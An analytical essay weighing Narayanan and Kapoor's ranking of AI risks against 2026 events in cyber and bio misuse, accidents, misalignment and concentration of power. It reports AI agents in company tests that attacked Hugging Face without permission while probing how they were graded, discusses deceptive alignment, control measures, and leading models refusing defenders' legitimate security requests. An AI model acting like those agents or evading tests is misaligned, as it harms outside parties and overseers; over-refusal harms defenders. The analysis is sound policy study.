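Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had given a more general reason for pessimism in September, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An attacker's software gets a clear signal when an attack works, and automated systems learn and act well on clear signals. Defenders often get no such signal. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but defenders work on live systems, where a bad repair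 can shut down the business. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive step and take responsibility for it. Chismon concluded that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

This is the strongest argument against Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism, because it explains why equal access to AI might not benefit attackers and defenders equally. It applies most to defenses that act by themselves on live systems, and less to finding flaws in software before anyone attacks it, the use Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize.

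Defenders have made great progress in that kind of work. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a correspondingly higher rate.

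Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many attackers were using software that security professionals had designed for authorized practice attacks, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In the history Kapoor and Narayanan describe, free tools for testing defenses helped defenders most, but in this case criminals and state-backed groups were benefiting too.

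The NCSC also reported that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that standard security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks are noisy and so fairly easy to detect, although this may change. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that ordinary downstream defenses work against AI-assisted attacks. But many organizations lacked those defenses, and attackers can now use AI to find a forgotten password or exposed system in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

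Another of their 2025 warnings has held up well. They argued that training models to refuse security work would hurt defenders, while determined attackers would build their own tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes how leading models often refused defenders' requests, and OpenAI responded in August with a more permissive model for defenders it had vetted. That response also suggests a way around the phishing dilemma, since a company can learn who its user is even if the model cannot infer it from the request. However, vetting helps little with openly released models. These were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber ability in 2025, and the AI Security Institute found that the gap had since narrowed. The institute cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the most recent advances.

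The evidence from 2026 counts against the hope that AI would favor defenders from the start, and better fits Kapoor and Narayanan's later warning of a rough transition. It is still uncertain whether defenders will have the advantage once they have fixed the flaws that AI finds. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organizations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan give similar advice, but with much less urgency.

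### Blocked biological research

The evidence on biological misuse is thinner and harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven subjects, including biological misuse, and describes malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) describes one case, in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how easily it spreads and evades the immune system.

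Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts with worrying features in a 30-day period, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026). The company described five cases in detail. The users in those cases had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research, but Anthropic could not be certain whether they intended harm or were doing legitimate science.

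So Anthropic had the same problem as the model in the phishing example, although it could examine far more than a single request. It acted anyway and has strengthened the limits on such research in its latest models. Strict limits are easier to defend for dangerous viruses than for marketing emails, because wrongly refusing a scientist does much less harm than helping someone start an epidemic. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a choice between models that are too strict and models that are ineffective, but when the possible damage is this great, a strict rule can be justified even if most of the people it stops are innocent.

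The users in the five cases were working scientists, which also complicates Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. The need for practical skill and specialized equipment is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but a working biologist may already have both. However, scientists usually depend on employers and funders who can check their work. The chikungunya proposal would still have needed funding, so a downstream check remained even if Claude had helped write it.

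Trained scientists with access to the scientific literature still went to some trouble to use the model, which makes it harder to dismiss AI's contribution on the grounds that the information is already online. But none of this shows that an AI-assisted biological attack has become likely. The cases may not even be misuse in the narrow sense, and the report cannot show whether screening and other physical barriers would have stopped someone who intended harm.

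### Whether the authors have changed their weighting

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more worried about cyberattacks. In 2025 they wrote that advances in automated bug-finding tend to favor defenders, and that restricting such tools would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". In their 2026 reply to Thompson, they accepted that AI might upset the balance, named the institutions most exposed, and called current industry programs to help defenders important but insufficient. They also described measures against biological attacks in more detail than before and wrote that AI may lower some barriers to information.

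Narayanan and Kapoor did not rank misuse above the other risks, and resilience was still their main remedy in November 2026. They later conceded that they had neglected dangers during the development and testing of AI, but this concession was about agents that acted outside their instructions, not people who meant harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan warned in their reply to Thompson, months before the Zero Energy test, that unless policymakers invest heavily in resilience now, events will force them into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

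## How it weighs accidents, arms races and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies' own interests, backed by regulation, to prevent most accidents, including those that competition makes more likely. They are calm about catastrophic misalignment because they think the danger may not exist.

### Accidents and the market

"AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that market forces will often give companies enough reason to prevent accidents. A company whose product hurts people can lose its reputation, its customers and eventually its license. Where these pressures are too weak, it recommends safety regulation.

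Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Of the four companies they compare, Waymo has the best safety results, and it reportedly has a strong safety culture and expands cautiously. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results. Critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as beta testers, and Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety. By the time the essay was published in April 2025, Uber had been forced to sell its unit, Cruise was about to shut down, and Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

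Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference in success. They argue that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its license, and that poor safety contributed to Uber's failure. But four companies are a small sample, and regulators, not customers, take away licenses. General Motors, which owned Cruise, also gave other reasons when it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding.

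Later events give the argument mixed support. During 2025 Uber, the careless company, began offering rides in Austin and Atlanta in cars from Waymo, the careful one. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin that June, with an employee in each car. In August a federal jury in Florida ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot software. The penalty was large, but it came six years after the crash, which is long enough for a company to sell many cars.

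Chatbots fit the claim less well. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to exchange more than a handful of messages with it. Google apparently never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Both companies had good commercial reasons to avoid the embarrassment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that little was at stake in either case, which may be why nobody looked harder for problems.

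The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. Their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, gives a worse example. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and spent hours posting abuse. The company briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

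Alexander and his colleagues conclude that the most aggressive users and companies, not the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis detector, but that caution does little to prevent accidents when a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone.

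Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the clearest counterexample, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. They are a kind of AI, and people have blamed them for many social ills. The companies arguably paid too little attention to safety, TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on these algorithms, and regulators were slow to act.

"AI as Normal Technology" explains the contrast between cars and social media partly by how easily people can trace a harm to its cause. After a crash, investigators can usually establish which car failed, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. If a teenager becomes depressed after years on social media, nobody can say with confidence what the feed contributed, and the research is inconclusive. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the first decades of the automobile, people did not consider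 safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. "AI psychosis" belongs with social media, because a chatbot user's breakdown can have many causes. So the market argument is convincing for robotaxis but weak for chatbots, one of the most common uses of AI.

For such cases, "AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments require more transparency and gather evidence early. It notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies on news reports. Journalists cover a crash but probably not a thousand slightly wrong medical answers, which makes it hard to rank accidents against misuse even by how often they happen.

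### Arms races as a cause of accidents

Competition can weaken a company's incentive to be careful, because reckless competitors may drive out careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such arms races an old problem with known solutions. American garment factories, mines and early airlines all went through similar races.

These races happened because companies could leave other people to bear the cost of poor safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs a company $10 million a year and prevents accidents that do $30 million of damage, of which the company would pay only $5 million. Skipping the precaution saves the company $5 million and gives it an advantage over a competitor that takes it. If a court makes companies pay for all the damage, taking the precaution saves each company $20 million, so neither gains by skipping it. Inspections and safety labels can have a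 similar effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor want each sector to have its own rules because industries differ in who gets hurt and who can inspect the product. In aviation, for example, regulators have held AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use.

"AI as Normal Technology" sees little reason to expect a race between countries to adopt AI carelessly, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. It compares AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, and fear of accidents at home turned the public in many countries against the plants. The paper also notes that US state legislatures considered 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens, despite talk of a race with China.

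The comparison is weaker than it looks, because fallout from the Chernobyl disaster crossed much of Europe and software crosses borders much more easily. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home so that its AI industry could win. They saw no sign of this in 2025, when the United States and China were competing to develop models, which worried them less than careless deployment.

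Events have since undermined that reassurance. In 2026, OpenAI was competing to develop better models when agents in one of its internal tests attacked another company, Hugging Face. A race to develop AI can therefore cause accidents even if every industry that later uses the models has good rules. Kapoor and Narayanan now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, to move them away from what they call a "move fast and break things" attitude.

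### What leaving out military AI does to the ranking

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from the 2025 essay, although they agree that it is an area of concern. This exclusion matters because, in their nuclear comparison, there was a race to build weapons but not power plants, and they analyze only the kind of AI that resembles the power plants.

The reasons "AI as Normal Technology" gives for calm mostly don't apply to weapons. Weapons are meant to hurt people in other countries, so the harm isn't confined to the country that builds them. An army has no customers who can leave, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to learn from its accidents. Slow diffusion may not help much either. The AI Futures Project names AI companies, government officials and the military as the three groups whose use of AI matters most, and notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800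 million with four AI companies in 2025.

Any ranking drawn from the essay therefore covers only civilian risks. Including military AI would raise several risks. A deliberate attack by a hostile state is misuse, a targeting system that mistakes a school for a barracks causes an accident, and two countries that hand more decisions to software because each fears the other are in an arms race. Without estimates for each risk, nobody can say whether misuse would increase the most.

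Kapoor and Narayanan have since shifted their position slightly. In September 2026 they named military AI and biological risks as specific dangers that society should invest in defending against.

### What "speculative" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They define "speculative" by the kind of uncertainty involved and don't use it to dismiss the risk.

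Narayanan and Kapoor call the asteroid YR4 a speculative risk and nuclear war a nonspeculative one. In early 2025 astronomers estimated that YR4 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a path that would either hit or miss, so the true chance was 100 percent or zero. The estimate reflected the limits of the measurements, and further observations settled the question. But if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, more observation is unlikely to settle the matter, because the outcome depends on events and decisions that haven't happened yet.

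Calling a risk speculative or nonspeculative doesn't indicate its size. A speculative risk could have a 50 percent chance of being real, and a nonspeculative one could be as unlikely as a particular person being struck by lightning tomorrow.

Narayanan and Kapoor need other arguments to show that catastrophic misalignment is unlikely, and they give several. One concerns the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do so. They reply that no organization would give a system that much power without first testing it on a smaller task. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They also think that agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period would fail at most real tasks before they became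 dangerous. In one well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race.

The argument from gradual testing works well against an AI that takes instructions too literally, but less well against one that behaves during tests and misbehaves once it has enough power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem, and they think the people looking for it have advantages, such as the ability to examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help.

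Alexander and his colleagues answer this with an analogy to espionage. Ordinary computer security can assume that most of an organization's own tools are not working against it. An intelligence agency cannot assume this about its staff, so it also tries to make sure its agents are loyal. Alexander and his colleagues agree that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, and that it might work indefinitely if AI never went far beyond that. But they expect AI to go further, and this disagreement about future capabilities matters more to the dispute than any difference over security methods.

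### The objection that the label hides a danger

Alexander and his colleagues also criticize the category of speculative risk. They interpret it as advice to policymakers not to focus on misalignment, and they think the distinction behind it is incoherent. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the chance of nuclear war at either zero or 100 percent, just as with the asteroid. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of the forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 percent and a quarter were above 40 percent. Alexander and his colleagues accept that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast, but consider this a difference of degree.

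They also object that acting on the distinction would be dangerous even if it were coherent. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a debate about Covid-19 between people who extrapolated from its rapid spread and people who trusted that very bad outcomes are rare. The second group could point out that a global pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily outside China. Alexander and his colleagues think that calling misalignment speculative repeats the second group's mistake of treating great uncertainty as evidence of safety.

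The charge of incoherence is only partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor never claim that anyone can calculate the odds of nuclear war, so disagreement among forecasters doesn't refute them. Their argument requires only that research can do more to reduce uncertainty about misalignment than about nuclear war. But some of the uncertainty about misalignment is also hard to reduce through research. Experiments might show whether a certain type of AI tends to seek power, but not whether a company will build it anyway.

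The best reply to the Covid comparison is that if research can reduce uncertainty, that is a reason to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. They want more funding for research on AI's risks, including joint projects between researchers who disagree about them, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

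Some invented figures show why this can be a sensible response to a large risk. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and preventing it would cost $60 billion. If the disaster is known to have a 5 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is $50 billion, so prevention isn't worth the cost. Now suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, in which case the disaster has a 50 percent chance of happening, and a 90 percent chance that there is no danger. The overall chance of disaster is still 5 percent, so the expected loss is still $50 billion. But research that reveals whether the danger is real would let a government pay for prevention only if it is. The expected cost then falls to 10 percent of $60 billion, or $6 billion, so the research is worth up to $44 billion.

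This only works if the research is reliable and finishes in time. If it misses half of all real dangers, the expected cost rises from $6 billion to $28 billion. A deceptive AI might behave well because someone is testing it, a problem astronomers don't have when they track an asteroid. Astronomers also had seven years before YR4 could arrive, while nobody knows when the danger from AI could arrive.

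Alexander and his colleagues are also right that the label has practical consequences, at least where two policies conflict. By supporting openly released models, Narayanan and Kapoor accept a greater speculative danger in return for less concentrated power. That may be a good trade, but it gives misalignment a lower priority. The type of uncertainty alone can't justify the trade, so Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their arguments that the danger is small.

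### The loss-of-control incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic acted against outside systems without their developers' permission. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described an attack on Hugging Face as the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack.

Many AI safety researchers saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment, which they expect to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Security practitioners mostly blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. In their September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan take lessons from both views but call the incidents "primarily a security story".

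Kapoor and Narayanan's own 2025 definitions suggest that the Hugging Face attack was misalignment rather than misuse. Nobody meant harm, and the agents did something OpenAI had not wanted while trying to learn how it was grading them. This kind of misalignment is much less dangerous than the paperclip maximizer. Kapoor and Narayanan also speak of an alignment failure, but they call the incident a security story, mainly because they think known methods of control would have prevented it.

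They don't think those methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want investment in better control methods, in turning existing research into usable tools, and in organizational changes so that companies use them. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. This goes further than their earlier confidence in the market, since the companies had strong reasons to avoid such an embarrassment and still failed to take adequate precautions.

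All this gives unintended harm more weight than it had in 2025, especially harm during development and testing, but it doesn't put misalignment first. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that preventing further incidents is urgent, but they would put additional money into control before alignment, and they reject the assumption that an AI agent acting on its own is inherently catastrophic. They care about what such an agent could do. They single out cyberattacks as the urgent danger because agents can carry them out autonomously. That priority no longer separates misuse from misalignment, since a criminal's agents and a company's runaway agents could do the same damage.

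They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, because they had paid too little attention to how unevenly its abilities develop. When they summarize what they got wrong, they do not mention their view that catastrophic misalignment is speculative.

They think the incidents support one of their predictions, that dangerous behavior would emerge gradually, because the misconduct became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is evidence against the idea that the first sign of trouble will be a catastrophe. However, people are most likely to hear about agents that hide badly, so the incidents are weak evidence of whether anyone would catch one that hid well.

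In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan had already accepted that much depends on a clear warning coming before it is too late, and he agreed that he assumes there will be one. He said that if none came, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right kinds of measurement. Cotra worried that powerful misaligned systems might work together against human control, so that people could not rely on some AI systems to keep others in check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did coordinate with one another, but they were far less powerful than the systems she had in mind.

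So much detail about that coordination is public because OpenAI let two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research investigate for six days. The researchers published a 91-page report. Platformer noted that nothing had required OpenAI to make that much public.

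## How it weighs systemic harms and concentration of power

In their clearest ranking of risks, Narayanan and Kapoor put systemic harms first. They write in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that if AI is normal technology, these harms become "far more important than the catastrophic ones", which include accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment.

"AI as Normal Technology" lists eleven systemic harms. Three concern work: heavy job losses in particular occupations, worse labor conditions and rising inequality. Four concern politics: concentration of power, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. The others are pollution of the information ecosystem, decline of the free press, erosion of social trust, and entrenched bias and discrimination.

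### The argument for putting these harms first

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its argument about systemic harms on the claim that they arise when people and organizations use AI to advance their own interests, even if nobody is malicious and no AI system fails.

Narayanan gave an example in *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Capitalisn't. Around 2018 he noticed companies selling software that supposedly judged job applicants' personalities from their body language and facial expressions in 30-second videos. He knew of no way this could work and called the software an elaborate random-number generator. Employers bought it anyway because it gave them a seemingly objective way to cut a thousand applications to twenty. They used it for jobs such as customer service and tech support, not for well-paid ones. The harm fell on the applicants,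 while the vendor made a sale and the employer saved time.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI amplifies existing instabilities. The employers in this example already cared little about whom they hired for such jobs, and the software made it easier not to care. Krugman (2026) makes a similar argument about the whole economy in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*. He asks readers to imagine AI arriving in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when incomes were far more equal, and argues that today's extreme inequality of wealth and political influence will magnify the damage AI does.

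"AI as Normal Technology" uses the Industrial Revolution as its historical precedent for systemic harms, which brought rapid urbanization, harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality. The Industrial Revolution strengthened industrial capitalism and provoked socialism and Marxism.

These premises make systemic harms look likely, but they don't show that such harms matter more than misuse. A ransomware gang also uses AI to advance its own interests, and it also does the most damage where something was already weak, such as a hospital's security. Ranking systemic harms above misuse requires a further premise. One possibility is frequency, since Narayanan and Kapoor consider exploitative business practices the most common way people use AI at others' expense. Another is that AI may weaken society's defenses against systemic harms, since these include a free press and democratic government,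 which are on the list of things AI may damage. Defenses against phishing and accidents, such as email filters and safety inspectors, keep working while criminals attack or machines fail.

### What the Industrial Revolution shows

The description of *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, a 2025 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, gives a different interpretation of this precedent. On this account, the Industrial Revolution first allowed democracies to flourish because countries needed educated and informed citizens to use the new machines and stay competitive. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, might reverse this by making those citizens unnecessary.

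The two readings are compatible, because industrialization could exploit workers and also give them bargaining power. But they lead to different expectations about AI. Factory owners had a reason to compromise with workers because they needed them. If AI removes that need, there is good reason to expect harms like those of the Industrial Revolution, but less reason to expect a similar recovery. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related doubt. When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to brain power, and it isn't obvious what they would turn to if machines replaced that too.

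Narayanan argues that people will still be necessary. In his 2026 keynote in Seoul, he compared future knowledge workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. He also said that AI translation had come close to human quality nearly a decade earlier, yet the number of human translators had stayed roughly stable. But in 2025 he and Kapoor had named translators as one of the few occupations with substantial job losses, which weakens this evidence. Pay can also fall, or work can get duller, even when the number of jobs holds steady, and he and Kapoor list worsening labor conditions among the harms of AI.

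### What the ranking depends on

The ranking applies only "if AI is normal technology". In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. They added that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. So if the view is wrong, the ranking may not be even roughly right.

A policymaker can fully accept Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking of systemic harms above catastrophes and still put catastrophes first, because the normal-technology view might be wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that the policymaker is 90 percent confident in the view. Systemic harms do 100 units of damage whether or not it is right, while catastrophes do 10 units of expected damage if it is right and 5,000 if it is wrong. Systemic harms are ten times as important as catastrophes if the view is right, but the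 policymaker's overall estimate for catastrophes is 509 units, about five times the figure for systemic harms. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because nobody can justify the inputs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's method also favors likely harms, because a median forecast includes inequality but leaves out a disaster with a 10 percent chance of happening. This can explain only part of the ranking, because they also argue directly that defenses can contain misuse and that runaway AI is unlikely. Without those arguments, the median forecast wouldn't support the ranking.

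"AI as Normal Technology" ranks systemic harms first, although it describes them as unlikely to be existential but "still extremely serious". The ranking must therefore rest on something other than the worst case, such as how likely these harms are or how many people they affect.

Narayanan gives a better reason in his slides, which describe protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets, as "also the best defense against catastrophic risks". A government that people trust can persuade them to follow instructions in an epidemic, and journalists can expose a company that hides a dangerous accident. On this argument, even someone who worries only about catastrophes should care about systemic harms.

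Narayanan's keynote also made the distinction between the two groups less clear. He considered a future in which AI systems own and run companies and hire and fire people. He called this arrangement "already dystopian" whether or not the systems are aligned, and said its consequences for human dignity and democratic governance were already catastrophic. In 2025 he and Kapoor had placed systemic harms below the catastrophic level. If losing democratic control is a catastrophe, some of the systemic harms they listed should count as catastrophic.

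### Whether slow diffusion leaves time to respond

If AI takes decades to spread, society should have time to correct systemic harms, which seems to count against ranking them first. Job losses are the clearest case. When an occupation shrinks over 20 years, many workers can retire or retrain, and a government can strengthen unemployment benefits before most jobs are lost.

Other harms are harder to correct because, like those of social media, they build up slowly and are hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation is too slow even if diffusion never speeds up. Delay can make concentrated power harder to correct, since a company that dominates its market has more money for lobbying and its customers find it harder to leave.

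More time also helps only if institutions use it. In their May 2026 reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, even though both sides of the debate support these measures. They blamed procedures and veto points that had accumulated over decades.

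The economist Luigi Zingales, who co-hosts Capitalisn't, accused Narayanan of "some wishful thinking". Narayanan had argued that doctors use AI cautiously because regulators approve medical devices and patients can sue. Zingales replied that powerful people in Silicon Valley want to remove these constraints. Narayanan said he opposes those people and doubts they are close to succeeding. If they did succeed, he added, it would be "a democracy problem" more than an AI problem.

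That answer resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that bioterrorism isn't an AI risk. It is unconvincing, because they list democratic backsliding among AI's systemic harms. If AI companies use their wealth to weaken the rules that govern them, the damage is both a problem for democracy and a consequence of AI.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor compare their change of focus to a distinction in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. On the decisive hypothesis, AI causes such a catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence taking over. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

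Kasirzadeh argues that the smaller harms interact. For example, false content reduces trust in public debate, and surveillance reduces trust in government. Economies, governments and social networks also depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the rest. When these systems become fragile enough, a modest shock can cause damage that previously only a huge one could have caused.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a severe shock hits a society once a decade, and that a society with healthy institutions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of never recovering from each shock. Over a century, the chance of permanent collapse is about 1 percent. If years of smaller harms raise the chance per shock to 1 in 100, the chance over the century rises to almost 10 percent, even though the shocks are no worse or more frequent.

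Narayanan and Kapoor say that their position differs from Kasirzadeh's because they don't expect systemic harms to be existential. They also object that Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas their own concern "is simply about the current path of capitalism". Malicious use is one of seven kinds of social risk that Kasirzadeh lists, along with discrimination, surveillance, job displacement and others, so Narayanan and Kapoor are distancing themselves from a theory that already gave malicious users a limited part.

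Narayanan and Kapoor don't explain why the gradual path would stop short of an existential catastrophe. Their policy relies on resilience to protect society, and they list harms that would weaken that resilience, which makes Kasirzadeh's mechanism plausible. But Kasirzadeh doesn't establish where the critical threshold lies, or how anyone would know that a society was approaching it. Democracies have also come through depressions and world wars without permanent collapse. The gradual catastrophe may therefore be as speculative as the sudden one, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense of the word. Their more modest claim, that the harms are serious even if society recovers, is easier to defend.

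### What they mean by the path of capitalism

One of Narayanan's slides is titled "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". On the podcast, he said companies often keep the profits from AI while other people bear the costs. After companies released chatbots, schools and universities had to change their tests and courses within months, and the companies didn't pay for that work.

This seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation, stated elsewhere, that commercial pressure will prevent many accidents and keep people in control of AI. The two positions are consistent if that pressure depends on companies paying for the harm they cause. A robotaxi company has to pay for its crashes, but no company pays for a decline in public trust, because thousands of companies contribute to it and nobody can work out each one's share.

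They therefore suggest that governments strengthen safety nets and consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which AI has harmed. They also discuss laws that would make AI companies negotiate with publishers under a regulator's supervision. They think many existing deals exploit publishers because publishers can't bargain collectively and the AI companies are much more powerful. None of these measures would stop a terrorist or restrain a runaway AI, so a government that put catastrophes first would have little reason to start with them.

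### Concentrated power as harm, cause and side effect

Concentration of power is one of the eleven systemic harms that Narayanan and Kapoor list, and they give it no special emphasis in the list. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, gives it much more weight in its report *Artificial Power*. The report repeats an earlier claim that AI "is fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". In this view, concentrated power causes many other harms, because companies that nobody can hold to account also shape markets and public institutions.

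In discussing accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor generally expect careless companies to fail, but they admit that this would be little comfort if a company were large enough to "take down civilization with it". Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and malfunctions, destroying data on a catastrophic scale. If a hundred agents competed instead, the same fault in one of them would affect about one device in a hundred. They conclude that such concentration is "a bigger problem than the possibility of AI accidents", and they cite it as a reason to favor resilience and decentralization.

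Concentration is also one of the main objections to nonproliferation in "AI as Normal Technology." Bans on open models and licensing requirements would leave fewer companies in the market, and more products would share the same models' flaws, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at the remaining companies would have the deep access to leading models that safety research requires.

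Markets may concentrate power even without government restrictions. In *Up the Stack* (July 2026), Narayanan and Akash Kapur predicted how this could happen. (Kapur, a visiting fellow at Princeton, isn't related to Sayash Kapoor.) They argue that selling access to models is a poor business because the leading models are similar and customers can easily switch, so competition should push the price toward the cost of running the model. Investors may put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that money in five years at a net profit margin of 5 percent, companies would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's current economic output.

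Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to sell products that are harder for customers to leave. An AI "digital worker" that serves every team in a firm would accumulate knowledge of how the firm operates. Unless the firm could transfer that knowledge to a competing product, it effectively couldn't switch. Narayanan and Kapur want rules on portability and compatibility before customers become dependent.

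This complicates the 2025 essay's remedy, which was to promote competition, partly through openly released models. Open models keep the market for models competitive, but they do much less for a firm that depends on one supplier's records of its work, because the firm would lose those records if it switched. However, Narayanan and Kapur are forecasting a danger that has barely begun, and large customers may insist on being able to move their records before they sign.

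### Central control or wide access

Policies against concentrated power can conflict with policies against other dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor write that defending against superintelligence requires people to unite against a common enemy, which means centralizing control over AI. Defending against people who use AI for their own ends often means making powerful AI more widely available, so that no single group has an overwhelming advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policymakers can find a compromise between the two approaches.

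In their account, the main options compare roughly as follows:

| Policy | Effect on a possible superintelligence | Effect on attackers | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict powerful AI to a few actors | Might help contain it | Delays their access, probably by months | Increases it |
| Make powerful AI widely available | Makes it harder to contain | Helps them, but also helps defenders | Reduces it |
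| Fund research on risks, build early-warning systems and protect whistleblowers | Helps | Helps defenders prepare | Doesn't increase it |

Narayanan and Kapoor hope everyone can agree on the measures in the last row. Where the other two rows conflict, they recommend cautiously spreading access while being ready to change course.

Victims of misuse bear some of the harm from that choice, especially small clinics and other organizations with no security staff to use the same tools for defense.

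In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government serious about nonproliferation would have to license new models, limit open releases and control access even to models that companies run on their own servers. They expect other digital technologies with dangerous uses to follow AI, so they expect a permanent expansion of government power over what people can build, publish and research. They describe the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk as a worrying example of such control. But they don't treat every restriction as the start of such an expansion. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, and they see some merit in testing models before release.

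Narayanan and Kapoor argue that central control could help create the danger it is meant to prevent. A developer that wants a model to detect malicious users might give it access to users' web searches. The developer might also keep large teams of AI agents under its own control instead of letting other organizations integrate them into their work. Both decisions give AI systems more of the access and autonomy that Narayanan and Kapoor want to deny them.

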